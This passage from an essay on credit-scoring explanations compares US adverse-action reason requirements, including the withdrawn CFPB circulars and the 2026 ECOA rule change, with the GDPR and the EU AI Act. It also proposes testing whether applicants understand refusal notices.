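In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed models that are too complex for a lender to explain. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, complexity is no defence, and a lender that can't say why its model refused someone may be breaking the law by using it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with lenders that use AI and choose their reasons for refusal from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms. Such a checklist may contain nothing that matches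 what a new model relies on. If the lender refused someone because of her shopping hours, the nearest item on the list could be clear but false.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that it should reissue even lawful guidance only where needed to reduce compliance burdens.

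The bureau withdrew its circulars, but the statute still requires a lender to give reasons, even if it uses a model it can't interpret. The circulars no longer represent the bureau's current view of what happens when a lender can't give those reasons. In the EU, by contrast, a binding judgment established that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain its decisions.

The bureau has since changed its main regulation under the Act, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the US National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes. None concerns the notice of reasons, but one may make the reasons less useful. In the new rule, the bureau asserts that the Act doesn't cover practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An older applicant who learned that her shopping hours had lowered her score would therefore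 find it harder to use that information to challenge the lender under the Act.

### Content, clarity and understanding

The table compares the three rules with the working group's questions and with the qualitative understanding that Ribeiro and colleagues asked for in 2016.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US reasons for refusing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main factors | which personal data the company used, and on what principles | probably, as "main elements" | yes, as principal reasons |
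| Effect of a change | one acceptable form of explanation | not mentioned | not part of stating a reason |
| Different results in similar cases | conflicting scores for the same person | not mentioned | not part of stating a reason |
| Qualitative understanding | close match | depends on how courts read "meaningful" | partial |

US law matches the 2016 criterion only in part, because the reasons given for a refusal include only what counted against the applicant. Carla would learn that her income was too low, but not that her clean record had helped. Ben could get a notice that correctly listed his income and his missed payment, but not learn from it that he had to fix both.

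The GDPR comes closest to the 2016 criterion. Its rules on concise, plain language, which require particular care with information addressed to children, largely overlap with the conditions that Ribeiro and colleagues set about the reader. The words "actually applied" correspond to fidelity, the requirement that an explanation match the model. But the law does not limit the number of inputs in an explanation, as LIME does with K, or set a measure of how close the match must be.

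The GDPR sets requirements for both the content and the clarity of an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act does too, in much less detail. The US duty to give reasons mainly concerns content, since the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones.

Neither European provision requires a company to prove that the recipient understood the explanation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, but an authority or judge can assess the explanation against that standard without testing the person. The US duty, as the sources here describe it, is likewise to give reasons, and none of the sources mentions testing whether the applicant understood those reasons.

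It makes sense not to require proof in each case, because a company can't make someone read a letter, and giving every refused applicant an exam would be absurd. But judging a text by reading it is unreliable. The Federal Administrative Court and the City Council of Vienna reached opposite conclusions about what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK. A regulator could instead give a lender's standard letter to a sample of ordinary readers and ask them what would have changed the result. Such a test would be cheap, going by Colin and colleagues' estimate for crowd workers.
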